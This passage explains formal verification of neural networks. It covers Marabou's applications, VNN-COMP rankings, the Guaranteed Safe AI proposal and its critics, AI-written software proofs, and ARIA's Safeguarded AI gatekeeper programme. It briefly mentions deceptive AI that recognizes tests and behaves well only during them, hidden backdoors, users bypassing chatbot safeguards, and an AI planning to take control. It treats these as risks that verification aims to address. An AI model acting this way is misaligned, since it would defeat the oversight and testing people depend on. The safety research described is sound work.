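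VeriX, by Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Barrett, uses Marabou to explain a network's decisions. An explanation is a set of pixels for which, as long as they keep their values, provably no permitted change to the other pixels alters the decision. VeriX checks the pixels one at a time. It lets each pixel vary, along with those it has already freed, and uses Marabou to search for an input that changes the decision. If one exists, the pixel becomes part of the explanation; otherwise, it stays free to vary. A 784-pixel MNIST image therefore takes 784 queries. No pixel in the finished explanation is superfluous, but checking the pixels in a different order can produce a different explanation.

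In such long series of similar queries, a verifier repeats work if it starts from scratch each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) has Marabou store combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that it has already ruled out. Those combinations remain impossible in any new query that covers only part of what the old one covered. On three tasks, including extracting minimal explanations, this made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

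An earlier project, DeepSafe, used Reluplex to look for regions around groups of similar inputs where the network's label provably never changes. For recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, Katz, Barrett and Yuval Jacoby replaced the repeated steps with a condition that holds at every step, so that a verifier for ordinary networks could complete the check. Katz's group has also verified learned controllers for computer networks, which decide things like how fast to send data.

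Some properties concern several decisions in a row. Guy Amir, Katz and colleagues searched for infinite loops in a robot's navigation by chaining k copies of its control network and requiring the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and such loops have also occurred in the real world. Another project used Marabou to check Decima, a network that schedules jobs on computing clusters, for whether users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating its needs. Marabou proved that they could not for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, but found violations in some.

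### How Marabou compares with its rivals

VNN-COMP has compared network verifiers since 2020. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and gets nothing for a timeout. The organizers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100.

Marabou came second in 2023, with the highest score of any verifier that ran on ordinary processors (CPUs). In 2024 it came third of eight, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. It was not among the seven tools ranked by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, or among the thirteen in 2026. These were the five best in the main track of 2026, out of a possible 2,400 points:

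| Tool | Main developer | Score | Settled, of 3,373 queries | Wrong answer or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | CEA List, France | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

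Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It far outperformed an older verifier from the same university, nnenum, which came eleventh. Bak also helps organize the competition, but the organizers score the tools automatically and publish the results.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. The set includes property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. The first 45 queries, apparently property 1 on all 45 networks, took PyRAT between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds each. In 2017 the successful proofs of that property had taken 2.7 hours on average. Newer hardware accounts for part of the difference, but a factor of several thousand must owe a great deal to better algorithms.

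Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs). Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can run for many cases at once. The simplex algorithm gains much less from a GPU because each pivot depends on the one before. α,β-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines to tighten the bounds (the α in its name) and builds each split's assumptions into the bounds (the β). The teams behind the eight highest-ranked tools of 2026 all chose the GPU machine over a CPU machine of equal cost. In 2024, the Marabou developers still listed GPU support as future work.

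Researchers still use Marabou to test new ideas. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), Davis, Zhou and colleagues, including Katz and Barrett, put more effort into choosing the first few splits. Their method tries ten candidates, follows each with a second split, and counts how many other ReLUs become fixed as active or inactive. A split that fixes *a* ReLUs in one half and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is higher for balanced splits with the same total. For example, fixing 5 and 5 scores 2.3, while fixing 9 and 1 scores 0.8.

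On 235 queries about patterns of active nodes, this raised the number Marabou solved from 30 to 47. On 120 queries about networks used in computer systems, the number rose from 82 to 94 when Marabou otherwise used its own splitting rule. The change made little difference on digit classifiers, and Marabou solved three fewer queries on one of them. α,β-CROWN solved at most one more query per benchmark, but it became 15% to 24% faster on the proofs that needed splitting.

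*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) uses similar trial splits to learn rules such as "if this ReLU is active, that one is inactive". A rule of this kind holds for the two-ReLU network. With these rules, Marabou and α,β-CROWN proved up to 34% more queries UNSAT.

### What remains out of reach

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let only a single pixel change. But it settled only 123 of 200 queries about two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. These two had two or three layers and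 classified about 60% of images correctly. The queries let each pixel change by at most 1/255 of its range.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark's designers had removed most queries with counterexamples. On other benchmarks, the organizers recorded ten wrong answers or missing counterexamples for ACT.

The best verifier cannot settle every query, even about image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six such networks. It left 2,994 of them (5%) unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. For one wide network the share was 14.3%. That network classified 85.4% of images correctly, but the verifier could confirm both correctness and robustness for only 60.3%. For a narrower version, the figures were 83.5% and 66.0%. The wide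 network may still be the more robust of the two, since the unsettled queries could account for the whole difference.

Verification for language tasks is at an even earlier stage. One benchmark uses questions put to medical chatbots and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden nodes then classifies it. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, finding counterexamples to 662. But these queries cover only the classifier, so the language model itself remains unverified. Members of the NeuralSAT team have begun work on the larger problem of verifying language models in *ZonoGPT* (2026), which aims to compute bounds for large GPT models.

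Soundness also remains a practical problem. In the 2026 main track, the organizers recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes largely to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Other errors were more serious. An intentionally simple baseline tool got 14 of the 100 queries wrong on a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT formulas with known answers as networks, using gadgets inspired by those in the Reluplex paper. α,β-CROWN made one error, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

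Marabou has had such problems too. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team found that its competition version was unsound on the vision transformers. Marabou had passed those queries to the commercial optimizer Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed even where counterexamples were expected. A certificate that a separate program can check would expose this kind of error, and VNN-COMP's organizers hope to eventually require one for every UNSAT answer.

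## Can formal verification guarantee that an AI system is safe?

A checkable certificate would show whether a verifier had answered its query correctly. Whether an AI system is safe is a much larger question, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes answering it with mathematical guarantees. The paper argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that their system is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do. David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the drafting. The core authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and Barrett is one of nine contributing authors.

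### World model, specification and verifier

The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either with a proof or with a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. The Reluplex queries had no world model, so they could only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Proving that aircraft never collide would also require a model of how the aircraft move.

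Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything humans might want, in every context |
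| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks that also use the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for humans to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates verifiers and safety specifications on separate scales, and calls for a verifier at level 8 or above. Rounding errors aside, a Reluplex proof reaches level 9 because it gives a sound bound on failure, but the specification it proves is only at level 3.

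Testing reaches the lower levels of the verifier scale, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find. A car that drives a million miles without incident probably fails less than once per million miles, but only if conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars. A deceptive system could recognize a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues use civil engineering as their model for progress. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

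### The "only path" claim

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already gone further, arguing that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. In their plan, AI discovers useful algorithms and rewrites them as ordinary code that carries a proof of its compliance, and secure hardware runs only code with such a proof. If terrorists tried to make a virus, the design software, the data center's chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a safety proof before operating. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy this way will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify.

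Both men also signed the 2024 paper, which requires less and is the only one Barrett signed. It accepts probability bounds as well as proofs, and it allows a neural network to remain a black box as long as the verifier approves its output. It also treats guarantees as one part of a portfolio that includes testing, and leaves open the possibility of other ways to obtain them.

### Specifying harm and modeling the world

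*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) criticizes both papers, and it drew a long online discussion that included Omohundro. Much of the dispute concerns the two parts of the guarantee that a verifier has to assume are correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves explain why the specification is hard to write. Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a definition of harm, but people disagree about borderline cases, and the effect of advice depends on who follows it. A measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimizes for it. They propose specifying less. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to formalize for a whole car than "this is a pedestrian" is for its vision network. AI systems could also propose specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications give different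 results.

In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, one participant pointed out a limit of this reply. Narrow specifications are much better at protecting a system from attack than at preventing it from harming other systems. A programmer can prove that a program resists attack because the proof concerns only that program. To prove that the program never harms another system, the specification would have to cover every machine the program could reach, since an innocent-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet.

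Two papers from 2025 examine theoretical limits on AI safety. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that specifying correct behavior faces fundamental barriers, partly because even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone does not make verification impossible in practice, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and the best tools still resolve thousands of queries. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human capability. They prove that a system people trust to be safe in this sense cannot also be AGI. Their result does not rule out a safety guarantee for a system that may decline to answer.

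Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so the proof did not cover the other 80%. Biology is even harder, because predicting what a new virus does to a person could mean simulating trillions of cells for years. An advanced simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 simulated minutes.

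A commenter called this a straw man, because a DNA synthesizer needs only a list of *certain* pathogens to provably avoid making them. That is a fair reply for known pathogens, but Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, which a list cannot do.

Their more general reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million gives a lower bound of 99.9%, but one in a thousand gives only 37%. However, justifying the value of ε requires observations of the real world, and conditions may change after those observations are made, which was also an objection to testing.

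Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach has only moved the problem, and that he would rather people analyze the threats directly. Another argument for the approach is that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated plan to take control, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker only needs to predict the effects of one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan.

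### Size and time

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that reasoning about the weights of large models is intractable. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, and treating its floating-point numbers as exact real numbers would make the conclusions irrelevant. The competition results support his argument, since the best verifier left many queries unsettled even on tiny vision transformers.

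Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking the outputs instead. An untrusted AI system could propose a plan for running a power grid together with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small trusted program would check the proof. This works for a network of any size, but it relies more on the world model, because the proof has to cover the plan's effects on the grid. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with verified code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If it can't, people would keep using networks and would still have to deal with their risks.

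Dickson predicted that AI would not give major help against significant AI threats until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Omohundro replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast has held up. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proving. He expected models and specifications to be the difficult part, and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs no model of the physical world.

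He also raised the practical problem that a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine on their desk, or the chatbot they use remotely, is the one the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper-proof hardware that also comes with proofs, but that hardware would itself have to be built and inspected.

### From a network property to a safe aircraft

A proof about the ACAS Xu networks can fall far short of showing that they are safe. One proof establishes that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching, but the proven property still permits any of the four turns, including one towards the intruder.

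The proof also applies very late in an encounter. It covers only aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and intruders flying at 960 or more, when they are at most 1,800 feet apart. Head-on, they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in under a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which moves the aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, even the best advisory would hardly help. Avoiding the collision depends on earlier advisories or vertical separation, neither of which the proof covers.

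A proof that the aircraft avoid each other would have to add several things:

- It needs equations for how the aircraft moves after each advisory, with allowances for a delayed response and for variation in the turn rate.
- It has to follow the whole encounter, because the system keeps issuing advisories and each one determines which network it uses next. One method encloses all the positions the aircraft could reach after one step in a simpler, slightly larger region, then repeats the calculation from there. The region can grow until it is too loose to exclude a collision.
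- It needs limits on what the intruder may do, such as a maximum turn rate. The guarantee lapses if the intruder exceeds them.
- It has to allow for sensor errors. If the distance reading can be off by 50 feet, the advisory must be safe for every reading within 50 feet of the truth. The figure of 50 feet comes from testing the sensor.
- It has to show that the onboard code and chip compute the same advisories as the mathematical network, including the effects of rounding.

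This project is large but conceivable. Aircraft motion follows known equations, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have already built models by hand for aircraft controllers.

A comparable property for a language model might be that it refuses a particular request for a nerve-agent recipe, whatever 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) the user adds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that covers about 10⁹⁴ prompts. Even if a verifier could prove that the first word of a refusal always scores highest, the model might still begin with that word and then comply, answer the same request when it is worded differently, or reveal the recipe in harmless-looking pieces over several conversations. To exclude actual harm, the world model would have to describe what the user already knows and can do, for which there are no equations of motion.

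Specifications for the software around the model are much easier to write. For example, a rule might forbid an AI agent from reading files outside one folder or sending money without a signed approval. Ordinary code can enforce such rules whatever the model outputs, and people can verify that code.

### Verifying the software that AI writes

Formally verifying code used to be too expensive except when the stakes were very high. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to change that. Language models make things up, but a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the model. Kleppmann would also prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

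Centaur's researchers have built several tools for this combination. Lean-SMT translates a goal from the proof assistant Lean into a query for cvc5, then rebuilds the solver's proof inside Lean. Pantograph gives a language model or search program direct access to Lean, so it can try a proof step, check which goals remain, and go back if the step fails to help.

The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem. The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on random inputs to find crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications that cover every input up to a maximum size, then proved that the compiled program meets them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs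 cover 123 libraries and inputs under 64 MB, and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. This is a stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, because a program can run without crashing and still produce wrong output.

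This work largely answers the objection about cost and, for software, much of the objection about timing. It also avoids the hardest modeling problem, because a processor, unlike a human body, is designed to follow written rules. The proofs still rely on a model, since they assume a simplified Linux environment on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than x86. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86. Like the Anthropic proofs, it applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on a bug-free compiler.

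"Does not crash" means the same for every library, but most specifications are specific to one program. When AI writes those too, a valid proof can be worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by employees of a verification company, gives an example. Researchers asked a model to formalize the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another benchmark, AI-written models of real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. Both results support Dickson's distinction between proving and specifying.

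In *Clover* (2023), Barrett, Chuyue Sun, Ying Sheng and Oded Padon warned that AI-generated code could have undesirable consequences without effective ways to ensure it is correct. Their method has a language model produce the code, a formal specification and a description in plain English, then checks whether all three agree. On textbook-level programs, it accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. It could still miss a misunderstanding that all three share.

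Verifying the software around a model, even against a perfect specification, does not verify the model itself. If a language model produces a harmful answer, a bug-free program running it will still deliver that answer. Verified software can restrict which files, accounts and machines an AI system reaches, but not what it persuades a person to do.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The British research agency ARIA is funding the most direct attempt to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple launched ARIA's Safeguarded AI program in 2024 to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In November 2025 the program dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities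 to arrive soon anyway.

Nora Ammann, another contributor to the 2024 paper, has since taken over the program. In May 2026, she set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* that moves the £18 million for machine learning to tools for AI-assisted modeling and proof. She now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, so the program aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Her open questions include how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them, which Dickson also raised, and how much the method still depends on reliable and aligned AI systems to write the proofs.

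ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects that share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The program is due to end in late 2027.
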